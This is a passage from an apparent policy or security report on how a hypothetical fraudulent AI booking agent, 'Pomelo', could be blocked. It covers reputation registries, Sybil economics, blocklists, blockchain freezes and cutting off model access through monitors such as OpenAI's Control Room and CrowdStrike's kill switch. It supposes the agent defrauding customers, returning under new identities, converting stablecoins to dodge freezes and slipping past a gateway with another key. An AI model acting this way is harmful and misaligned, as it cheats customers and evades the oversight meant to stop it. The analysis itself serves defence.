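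Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 percent, depending on the blockchain, included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent anyone the type of payment that agents typically use.

An earlier draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, so Pomelo could have refused to authorise the customers it planned to cheat. The deployed version accepts ratings from any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. Pomelo's victims can therefore complain, but its operator can also open a new wallet and use it to praise Pomelo or give an honest rival bad ratings.

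To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source wallet. This method may flag some innocent people, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can share a source. But in the largest groups, reviewers went through long lists of agents using the same scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of software than of real customers.

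They recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times), and requiring proof of a payment or task. The payment rule would help less than it seems to, because Pomelo's operator could use a second wallet to buy hotel rooms from Pomelo, get the money back, and lose only the transaction fees.

### Why a blocked agent can come back

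In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed why a network of strangers struggles to prevent it. Suppose each newcomer must prove that it is a separate machine by solving a puzzle that occupies an ordinary computer for a minute. Someone with 50 computers' worth of processing power can then pose as 50 newcomers. If the network doesn't test everyone in the same minute, a single computer can pass the test repeatedly and acquire as many identities as its owner wants.

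Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities in can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and how well coordinated the participants are.

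His result rules out a guarantee that every identity belongs to a different party. Deterring Pomelo doesn't require that guarantee, because its operator will stop bringing it back once doing so loses money.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled the incentive to return under a new name in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Players meet in pairs over many rounds, and each can cooperate or cheat. Cheating gains a player more in that round. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate except with known cheats. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so players who fully trust newcomers will be cheated repeatedly. Established players therefore have to treat all newcomers worse, including honest ones, until they have behaved well for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better.

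The same reasoning gives a condition for when a block deters. Let *V*₁ be what Pomelo's operator would earn by trading honestly under Pomelo's established name, and *V*₀ what the operator would earn by starting again as a stranger. Let *c* be the price of a new identity, and *G* the amount Pomelo can take before sites block it. Cheating and returning pays if *G* + *V*₀ − *c* is greater than *V*₁. So a certain block deters only if

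`c + (V₁ − V₀) > G`

For a blocklist to deter misbehavior, the cost of a new identity plus the value of the lost standing must exceed what the operator can gain from one identity. If the operator expects a block with probability *q*, then *q* times that sum must exceed the gain.

Suppose an established Pomelo earns $100 a day more than an unknown agent would, and a newcomer takes 30 days to catch up. Losing its standing would cost Pomelo $3,000, and a new identity would cost another $1. If booking sites refuse Pomelo within 135 minutes of its first fraudulent sale, it gains $375, so cheating loses money on average if the chance of being blocked is above about one in eight. If sites instead accept 24-hour credentials without checking for revocation, Pomelo gains about $4,170 and profits even if it is certain to be blocked. Fast revocation also helps honest newcomers, because sites can demand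 lower dues from them.

In today's registries, an agent that returns under a new name often has little reputation to lose. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95 percent of agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026 had never received a rating. Where reputations matter, an operator can fake a new one for less than a cent on two of the three blockchains.

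An operator can also buy a reputation. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that their owners can sell. The payment address resets on a sale, but the ratings stay. If a well-rated identity costs $200, Pomelo's operator can replace the agent's reputation for that price, however long it took to build. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that nobody can transfer. This would stop open sales, although a seller could still hand over the private key and promise to delete their own copy.

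The agent behind a well-rated identity can change even if the identity isn't sold. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread points out that the identity isn't tied to any particular language model. An operator could earn good ratings with a well-behaved model and then replace it with one that misbehaves.

### Making a new identity cost more

| Requirement | How a determined cheat gets round it | Whom it shuts out |
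|---|---|---|
| A deposit, forfeited for fraud | Takes more than the deposit before anyone notices | Operators without spare cash |
| Probation, with low limits for newcomers | Prepares many identities in advance | Honest newcomers who need large sales at once |
| Proof of personhood, with one identity for each human | Pays other people to sign up | People without the required documents or devices |
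| An allowlist of approved agents | Deceives or bribes whoever approves agents | Anyone the list's keeper hasn't heard of, or doesn't like |

A deposit is the easiest to include in the condition above because it adds directly to *c*. If Pomelo must deposit $5,000 and is certain to forfeit it for fraud, stealing $4,170 no longer makes sense. An honest operator gets the deposit back and loses only the interest, which is $250 a year at 5 percent. But if only half of all frauds lead to forfeiture, the deposit deters fraud as much as a certain loss of $2,500 would, which is too little. Raising the deposit to $10,000 would fix this but exclude more small businesses.

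Somebody also has to decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit. A proposal in the *ERC-8004* thread would have the accuser put up money as well. If the accused agent doesn't respond within a set period, the report becomes public and the accuser gets the money back. If the agent contests the report, it puts up a matching sum, and an outside arbitrator awards both sums to the winner. This would discourage idle accusations, but an accuser loses nothing when nobody answers, so it can safely target small agents whose owners are asleep or short of cash. Contested reports also require an arbitrator both sides accept, and strangers may not agree on one.

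Probation limits what a new identity can steal. If sites allow a newcomer only $200 of sales a day for its first 30 days, a returning Pomelo that cheats immediately gains at most $200 a day. But a patient operator will wait until the limit ends. Pomelo sold real rooms for months before it turned to fraud, so it would have passed any probation of ordinary length. One operator can also run 100 new identities through the same 30 days. Probation works better if each newcomer must complete sales with customers who have histories of their own, because producing such customers in bulk is harder than waiting 30 days.

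Proof of personhood, as in the root credential that Reid and colleagues describe, makes a ban apply to a human instead of a key. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme, in which each person can get a name only once, from an intermediary that doesn't learn which name belongs to whom. Under either scheme, a mistaken ban does far more damage because an innocent person can't start again. A company with 500 legitimate agents would also need rules for sharing one person's standing among them.

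A site that uses an allowlist refuses every agent that nobody has approved, so a new identity is useless until it is approved. This is the most reliable way to keep a blocked agent from returning, but whoever keeps the list may compete with the agents it judges. For hotel bookings, probation with a modest deposit seems a better choice. An allowlist is easier to justify for agents that control physical equipment.

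### Accusing the wrong agent

Sites can also try to recognise Pomelo when it returns by looking for things that are harder to change than a key. The new agent may receive its first money from the old wallet, run on the same server or send customers to the same bank account. The wording of its registration file is much weaker evidence. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 distinct texts among 98,702 agents with usable descriptions, and the 50 most common texts covered 77 percent of the agents. A site that blocked every agent whose description matched Pomelo's might block thousands that only used the same template.

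Even a very good test will mostly flag harmless agents if harmful ones are rare. If 170 of 170,000 registered agents are harmful, a test that is 99 percent accurate on both kinds will flag about 168 harmful agents and about 1,700 harmless ones.

- Of the 170 harmful agents, it flags about 168.
- Of the 169,830 harmless agents, it wrongly flags 1 percent, or about 1,700.

Only 168 of the roughly 1,870 flagged agents are harmful, so a flagged agent has about a 9 percent chance of being harmful. That is too low to justify either suspension, which required about 11 percent in the earlier example, or revocation, which required about 77 percent.

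A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged agents, would leave about 167 harmful ones and 17 harmless ones still flagged. The chance that a flagged agent is harmful rises to 91 percent, which is enough for revocation. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on ratings, a rival who buys bad reviews for an honest agent will cause both tests to flag it.

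Testing fewer agents also helps. Based on the shares that Xiong and colleagues report, only about 12,000 of the registered agents declare a service. If all 170 harmful agents are among them, testing each of the 12,000 once would flag about 168 harmful agents and 120 harmless ones. A flagged agent would then have a 58 percent chance of being harmful, which is high enough to suspend it while somebody investigates.

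### What email blocklists show about errors and appeals

Email operators have the longest experience with shared blocklists. Since the late 1990s, mail servers have used them to refuse messages from network addresses that send spam. When a server receives a connection from the address 192.0.2.99, it reverses the order of the four numbers and looks up 99.2.0.192 under the blocklist's domain name. If the lookup returns an answer, the address is on the list. The list's operator only publishes an opinion, and each server's owner chooses which lists to use and what to do with a match.

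When spammers move to new addresses, list keepers block whole ranges of neighbouring ones. This makes returning more expensive, because only about 4.3 billion of the older type of internet address exist. It also blocks innocent customers of the same hosting company. Self-created identities can't be blocked by range, since a new DID is a random string with no connection to the last one. A blocklist for agents would have to group them by funder, hosting company or credential issuer, and would risk similar harm to bystanders.

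Anyone who uses a shared list also depends on how its operator behaves. In August 2003, the operator of a list called Osirusoft, which was under attack, shut it down by listing every address on the internet. Mail servers that still followed the list began rejecting all incoming mail. A booking site that uses a shared list should have a way to override it, and should perhaps ignore any update that suddenly bans a large share of known agents.

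The best-known legal challenge to a blocklist took five years. In 2006 e360 Insight, an American email marketing company, sued Spamhaus, a British organisation that had listed it as a spammer. Spamhaus argued that the American court had no authority over it and stopped defending the case, so e360 won by default. The court awarded e360 $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to remove the company from its list. e360 then asked the judge to suspend the domain name spamhaus.org, but the judge refused. Suspending it would have disrupted spam filtering for many people outside the case.

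An appeals court threw out the damages and the order in 2007 but let the default stand. After a trial on damages, e360 was awarded $27,002 in 2010, which the appeals court cut to $3 the next year because e360 hadn't properly proved its losses. The courts never tested whether Spamhaus had been right to list e360, because the default had already settled that question against Spamhaus. The case is therefore little evidence of how often blocklists make mistakes. It shows that a lawsuit is too slow an appeal for a business that loses customers every day, and that even a list keeper who ends up owing $3 may face years of litigation.

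A blocklist keeper can offer a faster remedy by publishing the reason and date for each listing, letting listings expire, and having someone other than the original accuser review complaints. The keeper also shouldn't profit from removals. UCEPROTECT, another email blocklist, has charged senders for faster removal, which gives it a financial interest in listing more of them.

### Gab and the Fediverse

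The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers whose users can follow one another across servers. Nobody can expel a server from the whole network, but each server's administrators can block any other server. In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon, the Fediverse's most widely used software. Mastodon's developers opposed the move but could not prevent it, because anyone can copy the software for free.

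Many Fediverse administrators blocked Gab, some before it had arrived. The makers of several phone apps, including Tusky, also stopped their software from logging in to it. These people acted voluntarily, with no common boss, and together they cut Gab off from much of the network. Gab later dropped its connection to the Fediverse. The blocks did not halt Gab, which kept running throughout and still let its members talk to one another.

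Gab was unusually easy to block. Administrators already knew its reputation, so they needed no test to identify it and hardly had to worry about false positives. It also had a famous domain name and, by its own count, about a million accounts. To return under a new name, it would have had to move those members without revealing the new name to administrators. Pomelo's operator can abandon its name the day it is blocklisted, because customers arrive one at a time from search results and have never heard of Pomelo.

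## Freezing an agent's money and contracts on a blockchain

Pomelo's operator can abandon a blocklisted name within minutes but will be less willing to abandon the 50,000 dollars in Pomelo's wallet. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Normally, only the holder of an address's private key can move money out of that address, and there is no bank account to close. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to start trading with one another on blockchains before they do so in ordinary finance, because a software-controlled address can already use financial programs there without passing a bank's checks.

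Other people can sometimes override the key, depending on what the agent holds and where.

| Who intervenes | Speed in a real case | What it stops | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer of a stablecoin | 37 minutes (Binance, 2026) | Transfers of that token from a listed address | The issuer takes the address off its list |
| The holder of a contract's pause or upgrade key | About two days (KelpDAO, 2026) | With a pause key, everyone's use of the paused functions; with an upgrade key, almost anything the contract controls | The key holder lifts the pause or upgrades again, sometimes only after a vote |
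| The validators who order transactions | The same day (Cetus, 2025) | Every transaction from a listed address | Validators stop refusing the address |
| The community that runs the software | 33 days (The DAO, 2016) | Whatever the new rules forbid, but only on computers that adopt them | Another change of rules, which is very unlikely |

### Stablecoin issuers

The two largest stablecoins are USDT, which Tether issues, and USDC, which Circle issues. Each is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, with a table of addresses and balances. Basis Desk's *How Stablecoin Issuers Freeze On-Chain Addresses* (2026) explains that the contracts let the issuers lock an address, which they do when legally compelled. The issuer signs a transaction that adds the address to a blacklist inside the contract, and the contract then rejects any transfer from that address. The owner still has the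 private key and can see the balance, but can't spend it.

On Ethereum, the USDC contract also rejects payments to a blacklisted address, while the USDT contract accepts them. If Tether froze Pomelo's wallet, customers could therefore keep paying into it and lose their money. Anyone can easily confirm this kind of freeze by checking whether the contract lists the address as blacklisted.

The largest test came on 29 October 2026, when an attacker took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking unit. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM Labs' analysis, reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main sweep and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. AsiaOne's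 *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) reports that Tether's total soon reached nearly $1.57 billion and that the payments company Ripple froze roughly $200 million.

The analytics company Elliptic estimated that about 44 percent of the stolen funds had been frozen or seized, compared with about 3 percent recovered after the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. But Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) adds that nobody had frozen any of the 18,270 stolen bitcoin or the stolen ether (Ethereum's own currency) on Ethereum's main network. Neither currency has an issuer. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, and by 7 November had converted about another $175 million into bitcoin, as EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports.

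The speed of these freezes is only a rough guide to what would happen with Pomelo. Binance could reach the issuers at once, and its losses were obvious. Someone who has lost $200 on a hotel room will probably have to persuade the police to ask for a freeze, which could take weeks. The thieves were also slower than an agent might be. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made the thieves' decisions. The thieves also had $1.8 billion, which is too much to exchange quickly without getting a much worse price, whereas Pomelo could exchange $50,000 in a single transaction.

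Returning frozen money takes much longer than freezing it. Tether can destroy blacklisted tokens and issue new ones to the victim, and Basis Desk reports that Tether has returned about $1.2 billion after past incidents. Circle's contract has no such function. If Circle lifted a freeze, the thief could move the tokens again.

Binance therefore went to court in Abu Dhabi and obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* describes a "living list" of 26,000 wallet addresses that investigators can extend as they trace the money, which is useful against an opponent who can create new addresses at will. On 1 December a judge approved a six-week deadline for those holding the frozen assets to hand them over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). That deadline falls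 about 75 days after the freezes, which took 40 minutes. The court will keep the money separate while the parties argue over who owns it.

Binance is also pursuing the stolen bitcoin by attaching legal notices to Bitcoin transactions, according to *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026). A notice can't stop the coins from moving, but it may make it harder for an exchange that later receives them to claim it didn't know they were stolen.

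### Pause keys and upgrade keys

Many smart contracts have a pause key, which lets its holder switch off some functions in an emergency. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* describes a theft from a customer of the trading platform Lighter, whose security council paused withdrawals. Lighter said the pause kept about $5 million from leaving, but the attacker still exchanged $10.4 million for ether. A pause also stops honest customers from withdrawing, so it is hard to justify for long.

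If Pomelo wrote its own contract, for instance to collect customers' deposits, it would hold any pause key. It could also have written the contract without one. The contract would stay on the blockchain after Pomelo's server was gone, and could still accept deposits from anyone who had its address.

An upgrade key, like the one for the ERC-8004 registry, is more powerful because its holder can replace the rules. Arbitrum, a cheaper network that relies on Ethereum for its security, has a 12-member Security Council that can upgrade its core contracts immediately if nine members sign. The council first used this power to seize a thief's money in April 2026. On 18 April, attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service for earning interest on ether. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow ether, some of which ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

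Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council took the ether without the thief's key:

1. It upgraded the inbox, the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used the function to send an order that appeared to come from the thief's address, transferring 30,765.67 ether, worth about $71 million, to a new address that only Arbitrum's governance can unlock.
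3. It restored the original inbox.

All three steps happened in one action, so the attackers had no chance to respond between them. The post dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had appeared by 12:26 a.m. that day, so the freeze must have happened on the 20th. The attackers could still move funds held elsewhere. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* relays an investigator's report that they began moving money from Ethereum to Bitcoin after the freeze. Anyone who plans to freeze several wallets should freeze them at the same time, because the first freeze warns the owner that others may follow.

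The council could seize the ether in one action, but releasing it required approval from Arbitrum DAO, through which holders of Arbitrum's token vote on its rules. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that the token holders approved giving the ether to a recovery fund for the theft's victims, with 90.96 percent in favour. Bankless lists the remaining steps: a three-day delay, a second vote of at least 14 days, an eight-day wait, about a week for a message to pass from Arbitrum to Ethereum, and three more days. These add up to about 35 days.

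By then a New York court had forbidden the transfer. It issued a restraining order on 1 May, 11 days after the freeze, for families who hold unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, with claims of more than $877 million. According to Unchained, their lawyers argue that the ether is North Korean property because suspected North Korean hackers stole it. Arbitrum DAO has no office where legal papers can be delivered, so a lawyer for the families posted the notice in its online forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). ForkLog reports that the court papers classify the organisation as a general partnership. Partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts, which might make token holders more cautious about voting on frozen money.

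The council used the same method on 30 October, after the Binance theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) puts the stolen funds at 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth roughly $31 million at the time. In December, a vote on giving the funds to Binance reached quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

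Other networks could probably do the same. Basis Desk cites a count by the monitoring site L2BEAT in which 79 of 83 networks of Arbitrum's type give users no time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. An agent that moves its money to one of them to escape a stablecoin issuer may still be subject to another party's override.

### Validators who refuse a transaction

Validators are the computers that check transactions and put them in order. Their operators lock up some of the network's currency as a stake, and can lose rewards or sometimes the stake itself if they break the rules. If enough validators ignore transactions from an address, its owner can't spend any token held there.

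After attackers stole about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, on 22 May 2025, Sui's validators began refusing the attackers' transactions. The attackers had already moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum, but the refusals froze the other $162 million, as CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of the stake can block it.

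Refusing the thief's transactions did not give the money back, because only the thief's keys could sign a transfer. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organised a vote on changing the software so that someone else could sign. The change let a named address act for the thief's two addresses, but only in two transactions specified in advance, one for each address. Voting opened on 27 May and could last a week, but it ended after two days with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour. The Foundation left its own stake out of the count.

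The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could move it. Cetus, the Foundation and an auditing company held two each, so none of them could act alone. The limit on transactions and the shared wallet were better safeguards than Arbitrum had in April, when the council's temporary function could have been used to impersonate anybody. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sui's validators had already blocked the thief and could take five days to plan the recovery, while Arbitrum's council was trying to catch money that could leave at any moment.

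### Ethereum's fork in 2016

Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the vote on Sui to a decision about The DAO that had split Ethereum nine years earlier. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract and had raised about $150 million in ether. On 17 June 2016 someone found that the contract paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the member's balance. The attacker's contract responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal, and the fund kept paying because its records still showed the full balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

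The fund's rules happened to lock the withdrawn ether for about four weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. Developers first proposed that miners, who then did the work validators do now, refuse any transaction that moved it. They dropped the plan after researchers noticed that an attacker could flood miners with computation-heavy transactions that touched the fund. Miners would have had to process each one before rejecting it, and would have earned no fee.

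On 20 July most of the network adopted new software instead. It made a single exception to the rules, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds, but left the record of the theft on the ledger. Nobody could force computer owners to install the software, and a minority refused. Their computers continued under the old rules as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen coins, worth millions of dollars at market prices.

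A split like this, called a hard fork, is therefore a complete remedy only if almost nobody values the old version and the thief can't move the money for a month. Nobody would ask thousands of people to change their software over Pomelo's 50,000 dollars.

### Tornado Cash and the contracts nobody could change

Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum for hiding where money came from, best shows what happens when no key can stop a contract. A user deposits a fixed amount, say 10 ether, in a pool with other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws 10 ether to a fresh address by proving cryptographically that they know one of the codes, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, so even they could no longer pause them.

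In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korea. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service. Its website went offline, and Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC held in its contracts. Tether did not freeze its own tokens there at first, saying that no authority had asked it to. Anyone with a withdrawal code could still take ether out of the contracts.

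Some of the companies that help assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out transactions that involved the sanctioned addresses. On some days that November, nearly 80 percent of new blocks came through such companies. But Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a different validator proposes each one. If a share *s* of blocks leaves out a transaction, and every block has room for it, the average wait is

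`12 / (1 − s) seconds`

When *s* is 80 percent, the user waits a minute instead of 12 seconds. At 99 percent, the wait would be 20 minutes. To stop the transaction entirely, validators would also have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained it, and they didn't. Sui differs mainly in that no transaction goes through without wide agreement among validators.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law covers property, and that a contract nobody can own, control or change isn't property. The ruling doesn't help anyone who holds a key that can pause or upgrade a contract, because it relied on nobody having control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the contracts were still in use a year later. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*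 quotes an investigator who found that the addresses behind the KelpDAO theft had received their first funds through Tornado Cash.

### Should anyone have this power?

Many people in the industry think a blockchain should process every valid transaction, including a thief's. They expect that if anyone has the power to take money from thieves, others will try to use it for other purposes, so the only dependable protection is for nobody to have it. The Arbitrum case supports this view. It took 11 days for a court to claim the seized ether on behalf of people with no connection to KelpDAO. That claim may be justified, but a government could use the same power to take an opposition party's savings.

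Democracies have also used financial freezes against protesters. In February 2022, Canada's government invoked emergency powers that let banks freeze about 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest without a court order for each. A federal judge found in 2024 that invoking the powers had been unreasonable, but the ruling came nearly two years after the freezes, too late to help anyone who had needed the money at the time.

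Private companies have even fewer procedures to follow. Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, calls issuers' freezes a private justice system with no judge or deadline, and warns that a mistake could stop someone from paying the rent. Issuers also profit from delay, because they keep the interest on the reserves behind the frozen tokens. At 4 percent a year, the roughly $2.4 billion that Tether and Circle froze after the Binance theft would earn them about $260,000 a day.

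The best reply is that most of these powers already exist, and will continue to exist whether or not anyone uses them against thieves. Torpey (2026), in *Masks Off*, concedes that the response to the Binance theft probably blocked billions of dollars of theft, but argues that it exposed much of the industry's decentralisation as theatre. If so, declining to stop a theft doesn't make the network neutral, because the override remains available to whoever controls it next, and the victims lose their money. Inaction can also harm outsiders. Experts believe North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to help fund its nuclear program (Associated Press, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*, 2026).

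Most people who replied to Arbitrum's announcement accepted this and asked for limits. Several members wanted the council to publish the conditions under which it would act, say who may request a seizure, and report on each seizure afterwards. One pointed out that the council had removed the impersonation function but could add it again for any purpose. These demands seem right, and Sui's vote shows that a network can meet some of them.

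The argument for neutrality is weak for stablecoin issuers. They promise to exchange each token for a dollar in a bank, so they answer to courts anyway, and people who dislike this can hold ether or bitcoin. The argument is much stronger for the validators of a network that holds everyone's property, because a user they refuse has no other way to transact on that network. An issuer could answer much of Santi's objection by letting a freeze lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extends it, and by paying the interest to whoever turns out to own the money.

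### Pomelo's 50,000 dollars

Suppose the police persuade the issuer to freeze Pomelo's wallet while all $50,000 is still there. Pomelo can't spend that money, but it can still sign messages with the same key and spend the few dollars of ether it keeps for transaction fees. It can also continue the fraud with a new wallet, and at $4,000 a day it would replace the frozen money in twelve and a half days.

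The freeze is more effective as a deterrent, because money that a cheat expects to lose acts as a deposit, and 50,000 dollars is far more than Pomelo could steal in a day. But unlike a real deposit, which someone else holds, this money is in Pomelo's own wallet, and Pomelo chooses how much to keep there.

The agent could exchange its $50,000 in stablecoins for ether. At a fee of 0.3 percent, this would cost $150. Ignoring changes in the price of ether, the exchange is worthwhile if the chance of losing the whole balance to a freeze exceeds 0.3 percent. An honest business would hesitate because a 1 percent fall in ether would cost it $500, but a fraudster could accept that risk to avoid a freeze.

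| What Pomelo does before the freeze | Frozen | Still spendable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | Nothing except ether for fees |
| Moves $20,000 in stablecoins to a second wallet | $30,000 | $20,000, until the issuer finds the wallet |
| Exchanges everything for ether | Nothing | About $49,850 |
| Exchanges everything, then each hour's takings | At most about $167 | The rest |

After Pomelo exchanges its stablecoins for ether, the stablecoins belong to whoever sold the ether, often a pool of money from many depositors. Freezing them there would hurt the depositors without affecting Pomelo's ether. If Pomelo moved the ether to Arbitrum, the Security Council could take it, but nine members would have to sign an emergency upgrade, which seems very unlikely over 50,000 dollars.

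If Pomelo can detect a freeze before it takes effect, it can wait until then to exchange the money. Some issuers' controls require several signatures, and the first may appear on the blockchain before the last. A program that watched for its own address could react within a block or two, or about 12 to 24 seconds on Ethereum. Issuers can prevent this by collecting the signatures privately and publishing only the finished transaction. They should also avoid warning the operator first, even though a warning might seem fair.

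Ether is harder to use than dollars, so investigators get another chance to stop the money. If Pomelo's operator sends it to a large exchange to cash it out, the exchange can match the address against a list like Binance's and hold the account. An agent that buys its own computing with ether may never need the exchange. A patient thief can also obscure the trail with coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. By late November, Elliptic had followed $149 million of the Binance bitcoin into coinjoins, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

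To check whether a freeze has worked, an observer should see whether the token's contract lists the address as frozen, and then look for other wallets that received money from that address. An unmoved balance is weak evidence of a freeze. On 7 November, most of the ether from the Binance theft had not moved, although nobody had frozen it.

Even a successful freeze doesn't pay anyone back. *US Has Restrained $938M in Scam Crypto* (Stone, 2026) explains that the US Justice Department had restrained $938.5 million from overseas scams by October 2026, and that victims could get it only after a forfeiture case in court. If Pomelo's customers lost $200 each, $50,000 would repay 250 of them. But Pomelo sold real rooms for months, so part of the balance may be honest earnings, and somebody has to work out which part. The operator's other creditors could also claim the money, and they may have better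 lawyers than the customers.

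## Cutting off the model, hosting and domain names an agent uses

If Pomelo has exchanged its stablecoins for ether, its money is probably out of reach. But it still needs a model to plan with, a server to run on and a web address where customers can find it. It rents these from companies that can cut it off without needing its private key. A cheated customer has to ask each company separately, and each requires slightly different evidence.

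| Who gets the request | Useful evidence | Usual grounds | Time taken | How the accused can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's exact words, with dates and times | The provider's ban on fraud | No outside deadline | A form on the provider's website |
| Hosting company | The server's network address, the full web address, screenshots, times with the time zone | The terms of service, or a law the customer has broken | No fixed deadline | A reply to the company, then a court |
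| Domain registrar | The full web address, a screenshot, the name of any business the page imitates | Phishing, malware and similar abuse, or the registrar's own terms | "Promptly", often a few working days | A reply to the registrar, then a court |
| Domain registry | The same, ideally covering many names | The same, or a court order | The same, or whatever the order requires | The registry, or the court that made the order |

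### Hosted models and the 35-second benchmark

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Pomelo sends an access key with each request, and if the provider cancels the key, the next request fails. A provider can check a customer's complaint by searching its logs for one of Pomelo's made-up confirmation numbers. Providers often delete these logs after a few weeks, so they may not be able to check a late complaint this way.

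The best public figure for how fast a company can cut off a model comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs using models on the company's research computers. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model that is running. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
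2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The 35 seconds come from a cache of earlier permissions, much like a booking site's saved status list. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request. Most browsers avoid this approach, called hard-fail, but at OpenAI an outage mainly delays the company's own researchers.

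The benchmark covers OpenAI's most advanced research models, and the company is extending the system to its other research. Customers like Pomelo use a separate, more centralised service with its own controls, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how soon OpenAI would close an account. It shows what an organisation can do when it has a list of every job and controls every machine.

Deciding to stop an agent takes much longer than cutting it off. TechSpot reports that under rules OpenAI announced in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and must pause the activity if nobody can dismiss the alert within another 30. If both steps take the full time, the cut-off accounts for about 1 percent of the total. A faster cut-off also wouldn't have helped with an earlier alert that didn't lead to the expected stop, which Olivier (2026), in *Après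 les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, gives as one of OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures.

A company can also cut off its own agents without involving the model provider, if their requests all pass through one gateway. The security company CrowdStrike began selling this on 3 November 2026 under the name AI Kill Switch. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) explains that it blocks an agent's route to its models but doesn't yet end the agent's program. CrowdStrike plans to add that ability soon but hasn't given a date, and it is developing controls for cloud services, identities and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the feature a foundation for coordinated containment.

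This should work well for a bank whose purchasing agent misbehaves at night. It wouldn't stop an agent that had found another access key and could reach a model without the gateway. It also wouldn't help against Pomelo, whose operator chooses which gateway to use, if any.

Pomelo may also buy its model through a reseller, which sends many customers' requests to the provider under its own account. The provider could close that account, but this would cut off the reseller's other customers too. It is better to ask the reseller, because it knows which customer sent the text.

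### Weights that nobody can recall

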